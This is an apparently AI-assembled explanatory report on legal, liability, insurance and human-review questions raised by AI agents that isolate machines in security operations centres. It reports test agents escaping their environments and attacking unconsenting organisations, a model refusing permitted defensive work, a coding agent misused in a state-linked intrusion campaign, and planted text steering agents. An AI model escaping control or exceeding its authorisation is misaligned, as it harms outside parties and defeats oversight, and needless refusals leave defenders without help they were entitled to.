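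An agent can also become high-risk through its effect on employees. The list covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or that help decide whom to dismiss. A security agent could therefore become high-risk if a company used its records to rank staff by carelessness.

These oversight duties do not apply yet. The Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. For an ordinary company that wants an agent to isolate laptops, the GDPR and employment law are likely to matter more than the AI Act, even after those dates.

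### Permission from the model's provider

A SOC that uses an outside provider's model also needs the provider's permission. Anthropic's usage policy forbids using its models to break into computers, but allows security work such as looking for flaws with the system owner's consent. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which security professionals verify their identity to get fuller use of its models. Verified users are still barred from stealing data, deploying malware or testing systems without authorisation.

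These restrictions can hinder legitimate defence, because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, refused to work on one of SecRespond's hacked servers. A refusal during a real incident could leave the response half-finished, with a laptop isolated but the stolen account still active. An organisation that depends on one provider should find out in advance which containment steps its model will refuse, and keep ordinary playbooks for those steps.

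An AI provider's approval can't replace the system owner's. If OpenAI verifies a security company, the company may ask the model for help that others can't get, but verification gives it no new right to enter a customer's server.

### The EU's inquiries into escaped agents

AI providers have had trouble keeping their own agents within the limits set for them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. None of these four organisations had agreed to take part in a test, and neither provider could have authorised its agents to enter their systems.

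The European Commission's AI Office has since asked both companies for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as the first test of its enforcement powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites Euronews as reporting that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission is still assessing the replies and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

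The companies have a plausible defence because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents at all. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act seems to mean planned trials, and nobody planned for these agents to reach real companies. Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

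If a released model entered a stranger's server while working for a SOC, its provider could not rely on the research exemption. The SOC would also be subject to ordinary hacking laws, which have no exemption for tests that go wrong.

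## Who pays when containment is wrong or comes too late?

An agent with full permission to isolate a payment server can still be wrong to do so. The company that runs the server normally bears the loss first. It can then try to recover money from its insurer, its managed security provider (an outside SOC), its security software vendor or the developer of the underlying model. Most of them pay much less than the company lost.

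As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on who is liable when an AI agent contains the wrong machine or fails to contain the right one. In the closest decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument, so a company probably can't escape a claim by blaming its agent.

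### Two bad nights for the payment server

Suppose the agent mistakes a planned migration for a theft and isolates the payment server for four hours. At the invented costs used earlier, the company loses $450,000 in sales and spends $50,000 on repairs, for a total of $500,000. If instead a thief really is copying payment records and the agent leaves the server running, the delay adds $200,000 to the damage.

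| Possible payer | Route | Server isolated by mistake | Server left running during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Bears its own losses; customers may sue it | Lost sales and repairs | Investigation, notices to customers, claims and fines |
| Managed security provider | Service contract, sometimes negligence | Pays if it exceeded the customer's approval or was careless | Pays if it broke a promised response time or was careless |
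| Software vendor | Licence, sometimes negligence | Usually owes a capped sum at most | May also owe money under a breach warranty |
| Model developer | Usually through the vendor's contract | Rarely pays the company directly | Rarely pays the company directly |
| Insurer | The policy | Pays if the policy covers accidental outages and this one lasted long enough | Pays many of the costs above a deductible |

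The model developer is the hardest party to recover losses from because the company often has no contract with it. The company would have to claim against the vendor, which could then claim against the developer under a separate contract with its own limits. A company that builds an agent directly on a developer's model has a contract with the developer, but the developer typically promises little about accuracy in its standard terms.

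### Caps, disclaimers and approval in advance

Contracts for security services usually cap what the provider owes, often at about a year's fees. Many also exclude consequential damages, which can include lost sales. If the provider charges $120,000 a year and its contract has both terms, the company could recover at most the $50,000 in repair costs after the mistaken isolation, and only if it proved that the provider broke the contract.

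An agent's mistake doesn't necessarily breach the vendor's contract with the customer. CrowdStrike states in its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026 that it typically warrants that its cloud services will perform materially as its online documentation describes and consistently with general industry standards. If the documentation warns that automatic isolation sometimes isolates healthy machines, a customer can't prove a breach just by showing that this happened.

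Approving actions in advance shifts more of the risk to the customer. If the contract lets the agent isolate a payment server when two independent detections agree, and the agent isolates it on that basis, the provider has done what the customer asked. The provider is in a much worse position if the server was on a list of machines the agent may not touch. But advance approval also makes waiting riskier for the provider, because the customer can ask why the agent didn't use a power it had.

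Some vendors accept limited responsibility for missed attacks. CrowdStrike offers customers of Falcon Complete, its managed service, a warranty that covers certain costs of a breach, and it insures itself against having to pay. It reports no material costs from its warranties so far. Such a warranty would help a customer after the theft but not after the mistaken isolation, because that involved no breach.

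### Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike is testing how well contractual limits on liability protect a vendor. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Delta's computers in July 2024. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, claims it lost more than $500 million, and sued in Georgia that October. The companies' 2022 contract limits liability and excludes indirect and consequential damages, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to cap any award in the single-digit millions, less than 2% of Delta's claimed loss.

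In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike. Delta had already withdrawn its claims of product liability and unfair business practices. CRN reported that the judge dismissed the fraud claim, but The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a narrower version survived, accusing CrowdStrike of falsely promising not to introduce an "unauthorized back door".

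Delta's main obstacle is the economic loss rule, which generally prevents a company from using a negligence claim to recover purely financial losses that its contract already covers. Ellerbe was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments against the rule. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, the order describes both companies as "sophisticated business entities" that could have contracted out of the rule.

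Georgia courts have generally refused to let a contract excuse gross negligence, a much more serious failure than an ordinary mistake, so this claim may be Delta's best chance of getting past the cap. But Ellerbe has not found that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports that she assessed the allegations under the "indulgent standards" that apply to a request to dismiss a case.

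CrowdStrike's report for the quarter ending April 2026 describes the case as still in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. No trial, judgment or settlement appears to have followed by early December.

Both surviving claims could apply to a containment agent. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. A vendor that let a new agent isolate machines at every customer without testing it first could face the same accusation. The trespass claim rests on Delta's allegation that it had opted out of automatic updates. If a customer had switched off automatic isolation, it could also argue that the agent had no authority to isolate its server.

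Passengers have had more success against Delta than against CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike (2025) reports that a federal court dismissed the passengers' lawsuit because the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims about airline services. The ruling therefore didn't depend on how careful CrowdStrike had been. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that another federal judge let Delta's customers pursue some of their claims against the airline. A company whose payment server goes down could likewise face lawsuits from customers who can't successfully sue its vendor.

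The outage has still been expensive for CrowdStrike. According to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, its legal and other expenses, after insurance, were $60.1 million in the financial year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the next. The following quarter added $18.1 million, for a total of about $196 million. That is less than half of what Delta alone says it lost. CrowdStrike has also offered some customers settlements, which its insurers will pay in full.

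### When the agent blocks legitimate software

An agent can also harm a company that has no contract with anyone involved, such as the maker of a harmless program that the agent labels as malware and removes. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act gives security vendors some protection in such cases. It is best known for shielding websites from liability for what their users post, but it also shields companies that supply tools for blocking "objectionable" material.

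In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, applied this protection to security software. Zango gave people access to videos and games in return for showing them advertisements. It sued Kaspersky, whose software had classified Zango's program as adware and blocked it. The court held that Section 230 protected Kaspersky from the claims. One judge agreed with the result but worried that a vendor could use the same protection to block a competitor.

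In 2016 Malwarebytes began flagging products from Enigma, another security software company, as potentially unwanted programs. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes*, the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2019 that Section 230 does not protect a vendor that blocks a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the trial court then dismissed it because it considered Malwarebytes' labels only opinions.

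The Ninth Circuit reversed most of that decision in 2023. The court treated "malicious" and "threat" as claims of fact that a company can be sued over, but not "potentially unwanted program" (Tushnet, 2023, *The fact/opinion divide*). The majority reasoned that a product either contains malicious files and threatens computers or doesn't. Goldman, in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*, objects that threats "lie on a spectrum". Goldman has a point, since an agent that puts the chance of malware at 80% isn't claiming certainty. When the case returned to the trial court, Malwarebytes argued that it had told users how it defined the disputed words (Tushnet, 2024, *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?*).

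In the Ninth Circuit, a vendor whose agent blocks a harmless program by honest mistake is therefore fairly safe from liability to the program's maker, unless the two companies compete. Enigma's false advertising claim also depended on Malwarebytes making commercial statements, so a label shown to every user is riskier than a verdict that only one SOC sees. Vendors could reduce the risk by making agents choose from fixed labels with published definitions instead of writing their own.

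It is less clear whether Section 230 would protect a vendor whose agent isolates a whole computer, because isolation cuts off everything on the machine, not just the suspect program. No court appears to have decided the question. The two cases also concerned claims by the makers of blocked software, so a vendor can take little reassurance from them if its own customer sues over an outage.

### Acting and waiting can both be careless

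To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must usually show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused them a kind of loss that the law compensates. A well-known test of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm.

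Asking a person before isolating the payment server can prevent a needless outage, but the delay does harm if the attack is real. Hand's test compares the same two costs as the earlier rule for when to act at once, so the threshold for the payment server is again 71%. It is careless to isolate the server without asking when the chance of an attack is below that threshold, or to wait when it is above. If the agent puts the chance at 50%, isolating the server costs $250,000 on average and waiting costs $100,000. At 90%, isolating costs $50,000 and waiting costs $180,000.

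Harm to other people also counts in negligence law. If the theft would also cost cardholders $1 million, the extra loss from waiting rises from $200,000 to $1.2 million, and the threshold falls from 71% to 29%. A company that considers only its own losses could therefore wait far longer than reasonable care towards its customers allows.

Courts seldom calculate so precisely, and they give weight to what other companies do, but following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court found tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them at the time. If automatic isolation becomes cheap and reliable, a claimant could use the same argument against a company that still makes every containment decision wait for an analyst. Likewise, a company that lets an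 unreliable agent shut down servers could not defend itself simply by showing that its competitors do the same.

Many people harmed by late containment will recover nothing, because they can't prove a loss that courts recognise. In April 2026 a federal court in Georgia dismissed a lawsuit over a breach that affected about 26,000 customers of a cryptocurrency ATM operator. Orrick's *Court rules ‘speculative’ identity theft risk insufficient for standing* (2026) reports that the operator allegedly waited more than a year to begin notifying customers. The court held that the risk of identity theft was too speculative to give the plaintiffs standing to sue.

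### What the new EU product rules cover

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets injured people claim compensation without proving carelessness. They must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused their damage. The directive applies to products first supplied or used in the EU from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including online services and AI systems, as IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes.

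Only natural persons have this right to compensation, so the company with the broken payment server has no claim of its own. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Compensation includes the financial losses that result from any of these.

Most business interruption therefore falls outside the directive. The lost sales are a company's loss, the server is business property, and the payment records are business data. A shopper whose payments fail for an hour suffers only inconvenience or financial loss, and under the directive's preamble, purely economic loss does not by itself trigger liability.

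But the directive does cover some containment mistakes. If a defective agent wipes an employee's own phone and destroys family photos, the employee may have a claim. If it isolates a hospital system and a patient is injured as a result, the patient may have a much larger one. Under the directive, no contract can limit liability to the injured person, so the vendor's contract with the hospital doesn't affect either claim.

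Late containment can also count as a defect. Courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, as a security agent does when it misses an attack. But a missed attack does not automatically prove a defect, because the test is how much safety people are entitled to expect. A criminal's part in causing the injury does not reduce the vendor's liability to the patient.

The directive also lets the patient claim from both the model's developer and the agent's vendor if the model is a defective component that makes the agent defective. A hospital that develops its own agent could count as the manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes organisations that make products for their own use.

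The EU has no similar law for other losses that AI causes. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports that the European Commission withdrew a proposal on AI liability in 2025 and that members of the European Parliament disagree over whether to revive such rules. A company that loses sales must still rely on its contracts and national negligence law.

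### What the records have to show

In any of these disputes, the parties will argue about what the agent knew when it acted. The telemetry may look very different a week later, after investigators have found the rest of the attack or established that there was none. A company that wants to defend the decision should therefore keep:

- the alert and every record the agent retrieved, as they stood at the time
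- the agent's searches, including those that found nothing
- the versions of the model, its instructions and its tools
- the rule that allowed the action, or the name of the person who approved it and what that person saw
- each command, its result, and when someone reversed it

The agent's own explanation is useful but weaker evidence, because a language model can write a plausible account that doesn't match what led to its decision. Running the agent again won't prove why it acted either, because the same model can answer differently the second time, and its developer may have retired it by the time of a trial.

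Under the Product Liability Directive, the court presumes that a product was defective if the claimant has a plausible case and the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption, but that is hard without records.

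Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Microsoft keeps audit logs for 180 days by default, which is far too short. The records also need to be stored where an intruder can't delete them. These records can hurt the company that keeps them, for example by showing that an analyst ignored the agent's warning for three hours, but a company that deletes evidence once it expects a lawsuit can face penalties for the deletion itself.

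### Insurance

Cyber insurance policies often treat accidental outages, such as one caused by a mistaken isolation, differently from attacks. Some don't cover accidental outages, or cover them only up to a lower limit. Many policies also pay for lost income only after a waiting period, commonly 8 to 12 hours, so they might pay nothing for the payment server's four-hour outage. Coverage for costs such as investigating a theft and notifying customers usually has a deductible but no waiting period. If the deductible is $50,000, the policy could pay $150,000 of the $200,000 that late containment added.

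Collecting on a cyber insurance claim can take years. Two years after the CrowdStrike outage, a cyber insurer told an Illinois federal court that it owed United Airlines nothing because others had already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. Southwest Airlines has been fighting an insurer over a 2016 computer failure. In that case, a court allowed policyholders to seek unpaid benefits as damages under state insurance law, and possibly triple that amount, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win*.

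Insurers differ on how much AI risk they will cover. Since January 2026, standard forms from Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording for much of the US industry, have let insurers exclude losses caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so the exclusion matters more to a hospital than to a shop with a broken payment server. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies that covers almost any use of AI. If a managed security provider's policy had such an exclusion, a customer could win its case against the provider, but the provider might be unable to pay.

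Coalition, a cyber insurer, has instead added wording that explicitly covers security failures caused by AI, and some insurers at Lloyd's of London sell cover for the mistakes of AI tools. Terms vary between insurers, so a company has to check its own policy before giving an agent new powers. A broad exclusion may apply even if the agent only gave advice, in which case requiring a person's approval would not restore the cover.

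### Duties on managers and deadlines for reports

EU law also makes senior managers responsible. Under the NIS2 Directive, which covers larger organisations in sectors such as energy, health and managed security services, they must approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. National law must allow those managers to be held liable for failures. DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, gives the management of banks and other financial firms final responsibility for technology risk. Managers who let an agent shut down servers without asking what the shutdown might break would struggle to show that they had met these duties.

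American directors appear to face less legal risk, judging by the CrowdStrike outage. Shareholders brought several lawsuits on the company's behalf, accusing its officers and directors of breaching their duties. By the end of April 2026, courts had dismissed all the remaining suits.

A serious incident also starts a clock for reporting it to the authorities.

| EU rule | Who reports | First report | Later reports |
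|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Organisations in the listed sectors | Within 24 hours | A fuller report within 72 hours, then a final one within a month |
| DORA | Financial firms | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | An update within 72 hours, then a final report within a month |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | Within 24 hours | A fuller report within 72 hours, then a final one |

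The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting deadlines took effect on 11 September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they apply to flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and to severe incidents that affect a product's security. If attackers were using planted text to steer a vendor's agent, the vendor might have to report it.

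Under NIS2, an event that makes a service unavailable can be an incident even if there was no attacker, so a company in a listed sector may have to report a severe outage caused by its own agent. In the case of the missed theft, the time limit for reporting runs from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident. It is unclear when that happens if the agent records signs of a theft at two in the morning and nobody reads its report until Monday. No court appears to have decided whether an organisation counts as aware of something that only its agent has found.

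### Does liability favour leaving the decision to a person?

A company that considers only its own costs has a reason to want an approval gate. Under the insurance terms above, it pays $50,000 for late containment but the full $500,000 for a mistaken outage. This raises its threshold for isolating the payment server without approval from 71% to 91% (500,000 ÷ 550,000). Between those probabilities, the company has an incentive to wait even though waiting does more harm than acting.

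The provider may have the opposite incentive. If the customer has approved isolation in advance, the provider may owe nothing for an outage but could owe money for missing the theft. If liability were its only concern, it would isolate the server on slight suspicion, but it would soon lose customers if it kept taking them offline. The cardholders would also want the agent to act early, because the threshold was 29% when their losses were included. At a 50% chance of attack, the company would want the agent to wait, while the provider and the cardholders would want it to act.

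Requiring human approval can help a software vendor, which can argue that the customer made the decision. It helps the customer much less, because an employer is generally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, just as Air Canada was liable for its chatbot's mistake. An approval is good evidence of reasonable care if the person who gave it saw the relevant records and had time to read them. A company that requires approval overnight but has nobody available to give it has probably made its legal position worse.

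## What does waiting for a person cost, and does the person catch the errors?

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions gives an attacker extra time. It benefits the organisation only if that person stops mistaken actions. Security companies publish figures on attackers' speed every year, but good experiments on the people who check an agent's work are rare.

### How fast intruders spread

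The usual measure is breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access to one machine and their first move to another. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. It calls the average a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year.

An analyst has less than 29 minutes to respond, because that time is measured from when the intruder gets in rather than from when an alert appears. In the laptop case, the thief connected to the payment server 20 minutes after signing in, and that connection set off the alert. An agent or an analyst could have limited what the thief did next, but neither could have prevented that connection.

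CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group, SNARKY SPIDER, that steals data without moving between machines. It tricks employees over the phone, takes over the single account that opens their online applications, and copies data from those applications. The group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. An analyst who needed ten minutes to approve locking the account would have been too late to prevent the theft.

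*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, reports an even shorter time. When one criminal group broke in and passed its access to another, the median time to the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This figure measures the hand-off, not how quickly the attack spreads. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection, so the hand-off can be almost immediate even if the second group does nothing for days. Only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved a hand-off, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

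Mandiant's data also suggest that waiting half an hour for approval often makes little difference, because intruders had already been inside a network for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. Speed matters most when an attack sets off an alert early and does its damage soon afterwards.

Both companies' figures come from limited samples. CrowdStrike measures breakout time using telemetry from its own customers, which leaves out intruders who never reach a second machine. Mandiant draws on more than 500,000 hours of its own investigations, presumably at organisations with problems serious enough to need outside help. Both companies also benefit commercially from fast attackers, because CrowdStrike sells EDR software and threat hunting and Mandiant sells incident response. The share of attacks that spread within ten minutes would be more useful to a SOC than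 an average, because an average of 29 minutes could reflect many moderately fast attacks or a mixture of very fast and very slow ones.

### Attacks run largely by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each campaign. At its busiest the agent made several requests a second. It also reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its findings, as a SOC must with its own agent. Anthropic sells the model and could see only what happened on its own accounts.

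The escaped test agents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 also attacked real organisations without being told to. But these disclosures don't show how often criminals let AI run their attacks. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organisational failures.

CrowdStrike reports an 89% rise in "AI-enabled" attacks in 2025, but that category includes attackers who used AI only to speed up part of their work. Its threat hunters also get 2.5 times as many leads from AI agents' activity as from people's, though a lead is only something worth checking. CrowdStrike generates more than 14 million leads a day and sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads.

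AI attackers aren't always fast, either. In the training exercise described earlier, an attacker running on Claude Opus 4.6 needed about four hours to take control of a corporate network that nobody was defending. The main reasons to let agents act without approval are therefore the speed of the fastest human criminals and the reasonable expectation that better AI will let more attackers match it.

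### Why the faster policy stopped fewer attacks

Canale compared two policies for handling alerts in a simulation of a SOC facing 73 attacks over two days. Under the first, a person reviewed every alert, with delays that depended on working hours. Under the second, an agent isolated the affected computer or account at once if it was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed the alert if it judged the activity harmless, and sent the remaining alerts to a person.

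| | A person reviews every alert | The agent acts at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic containments a day | None | 16, of which 2 hit harmless targets |

Only 39 of the 73 attacks set off an alert, so neither policy could have contained the rest. The person contained most of those 39, and the agent contained fewer than half.

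The agent did worse because it closed alerts about real attacks. If each containment answered one alert, the agent acted on 16 of the 76 alerts a day, passed 6 to a person and closed about 54, which nobody reviewed. In Canale's triage tests on the same two days, the models closed every alert for between 12 and 17 of the 39 detected attacks, which is about enough to explain the gap of 15 between the two policies.

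The simulation is therefore better evidence against letting agents close alerts than against letting them isolate machines. Canale did not test a policy in which the agent isolates a machine immediately when it is confident and a person reviews everything else. It would still need about 60 reviews a day, so it would save little work, but it might keep most of the agent's speed and most of the human reviewer's thoroughness.

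The difference in speed is also less certain than it looks, because the 8.9-minute median covers 17 attacks and the 28.7-minute median covers 32. The extra attacks may have been harder to recognise. The medians don't show how much time the agent saved on any particular attack.

One of the wrongful containments cut off an engineer who was fixing an incident. Raising the required confidence to 95% only slightly reduced the share of actions that hit harmless targets, from 2 in 16 to 1.3 in 14. That share would probably be much higher in a real company, because the simulation had about 49 attacks a day among only 200 employees. The results also come from a single run, and the simulated reviewer seems to be slow but never wrong, whereas real reviewers make mistakes.

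### What practitioners expect to go wrong

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work in the SOCs of 17 organisations, mostly in Western Europe, between January 2025 and April 2026. All 25 had used language models. The researchers asked them to rate five risks: invented information, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance. Over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's output without the required check, got the highest rating in almost every interview.

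One SOC manager predicted that analysts would use the model, see that it works, and one day skip the review because that is easier, "and then they skip it again and again". A few other interviewees admitted that they already did not always check a model's output. The true number may be higher, since people don't like to admit this to researchers.

The interviewees blamed time pressure, exhaustion, inexperience and explanations that sound logical even when they are wrong. They also said that analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. This is a problem for approval gates, because organisations use them partly to make sure that someone is responsible.

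The interviewees disagreed about automatic response. One analyst considered it too risky. Another thought that acting late was the greater risk, because if an account is locked by accident, "the admin can unlock it the next day". Both could be right if they had different actions in mind. Locking an ordinary employee's account overnight usually does little harm, so under the earlier threshold rule even a modest chance of an attack justifies it. Locking an account that runs the payroll could do more harm, so it would require a higher chance of an attack.

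Most interviewees wanted people to make the final decision. A majority also wanted models to lean towards false positives, which people could then reject. One head of security described the change in what SOCs fear: "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." But a model that leans towards false positives is safe to connect to containment tools only if people are good at rejecting the false positives.

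### Do reviewers catch the agent's mistakes?

The best test so far suggests that human reviewers catch only about half of an agent's errors. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had professional security analysts judge real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 analysts saw the verdict and reasons of Microsoft's triage agent, while another group of 52 worked without it. Each analyst judged 25 emails, and the researchers had reversed the agent's verdict on two of them, one malicious and one harmless. They told the first group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

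| Planted mistake | Analysts who got it wrong without the agent | Analysts who got it wrong with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email marked harmless | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless email marked malicious | 48% | 54% |

The first row shows over-reliance on the agent. Analysts missed attacks they would have recognised by themselves because the agent had called the attacks harmless. The difference in the second row is small enough to be due to chance, and Bono concludes that analysts were not "rubber-stamping" the agent's malicious verdicts.

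That conclusion is fair, but it offers little reassurance to a SOC that relies on an approval gate. A request to isolate a computer is a "malicious" verdict with an action attached, and more than half of the analysts agreed with that verdict when it was wrong. They agreed because they found harmless emails hard to recognise, with or without the agent's advice, not because they deferred to it.

Suppose an agent makes 100 containment requests, of which 80 are justified. If reviewers behave as in Bono's trial, where they confirmed 88% of the agent's correct malicious verdicts and 54% of its wrong ones, they will approve about 70 of the justified requests and 11 of the other 20. Review therefore stops nine mistakes, but also ten responses to real attacks. Precision rises from 80% to 87%, but the approved responses are delayed.

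The 54% is a rough figure because each of the 56 analysts saw only one mistake of that kind. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 67%. All the mistakes also came from a set of five emails. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless email, which gave them a reason to call doubtful cases malicious. Someone deciding whether to shut down a payment server would have a strong reason to call doubtful cases harmless. The rise from 17% to 46% is the result least flattering to the agent, so Microsoft's interest in selling the agent is no reason to doubt it.

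Bono recommends that analysts not review the emails an agent calls harmless, because analysts mostly agree with the agent. This would save a lot of time, but every attack the agent missed would get through. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict still caught 54% of those attacks, and analysts who didn't see it caught 83%.

Hiding the verdict until the analyst has decided might therefore work better. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this approach reduced over-reliance. But the analyst has to repeat the whole investigation, so the approach suits a rare decision about a critical server better than dozens of routine ones.

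Better explanations are a less reliable remedy. According to the same summary, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem from scratch. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees observed that a model can give sound reasoning for a wrong answer. The log record of the laptop's connection to the payment server probably helps a reviewer more than a persuasive paragraph about it.

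Banstola, Irving and colleagues followed this principle when they built an agent for a university's SOC (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026). Two of the researchers worked there as analysts during the 14-month study. The agent could look things up but not change anything, and it presented its evidence as an analyst would, with screenshots of the pages it had consulted. During the last four months, when other analysts could use it too, they reused its output in more than 90% of cases.

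The 90% figure is hard to interpret. The agent may have been right, since most of the tickets concerned harmless activity, but analysts who had stopped checking would have produced the same figure. Only planted mistakes like Bono's can distinguish these explanations. A SOC could plant some in its own approval queue to find out how many its reviewers catch.

### How many requests can one analyst check?

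Bono's analysts took about two minutes per email. (The paper labels the times as seconds, but they are consistent only as minutes.) At that pace, one analyst can check at most 30 requests an hour. The survey cited earlier found that the average SOC team receives 4,484 alerts a day, and reviewing them all would take 149 hours, or nearly 19 eight-hour shifts. Reviewing only the containments an agent proposes is much more manageable, since Canale's agent made 16 a day.

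Daily totals hide the time that requests spend in a queue, though. If requests arrive at random and some reviews take longer than others, a standard queueing model gives the average time from request to decision:

time to decision = s / (1 − rs)

Here s is the average length of a review and r is the number of requests per unit of time, so reviews take up a share rs of the analyst's time. The table compares two-minute and ten-minute reviews. Ten minutes is an assumption, but an analyst could easily need that long to find out what a server does and who depends on it.

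| Share of the analyst's time taken up | Two-minute reviews | Ten-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 minutes (15 requests an hour) | 20 minutes (3 an hour) |
| 80% | 10 minutes (24 an hour) | 50 minutes (4.8 an hour) |
| 90% | 20 minutes (27 an hour) | 100 minutes (5.4 an hour) |

An analyst who spends ten minutes on each review can therefore handle fewer than four requests an hour if the average time from request to decision is to stay within 29 minutes. The model also underestimates the wait, because one attack can set off many alerts at once, so the queue is longest when delay does the most harm. If nobody is on duty at two in the morning, a request made then waits until someone arrives.

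A SOC can shorten the queue by hiring more analysts or by having each one check less. Checking less does no harm at first. If the agent is right 99% of the time and makes 16 requests a day, its analysts will see a wrong request about once every six days. An analyst who approves everything unread will also be right 99% of the time, and will have a much shorter queue than a careful colleague. As the agent improves, its reviewers get less practice at rejecting requests.

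### What the reviewer sees

Users of coding agents already approve many actions, with discouraging results. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and found that failures in user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80, the agent's actions ran without a prompt, in some cases because users had switched prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For instance, it might show a short command to run a script but not what the script would do.

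An approval prompt in a security operations center could easily leave out the consequences of an action. For example, a prompt to isolate a server might give the server's name without mentioning that it hosts the payroll virtual machines. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line. It also warns that an "always allow" button reduces fatigue by quietly expanding what the agent may do.

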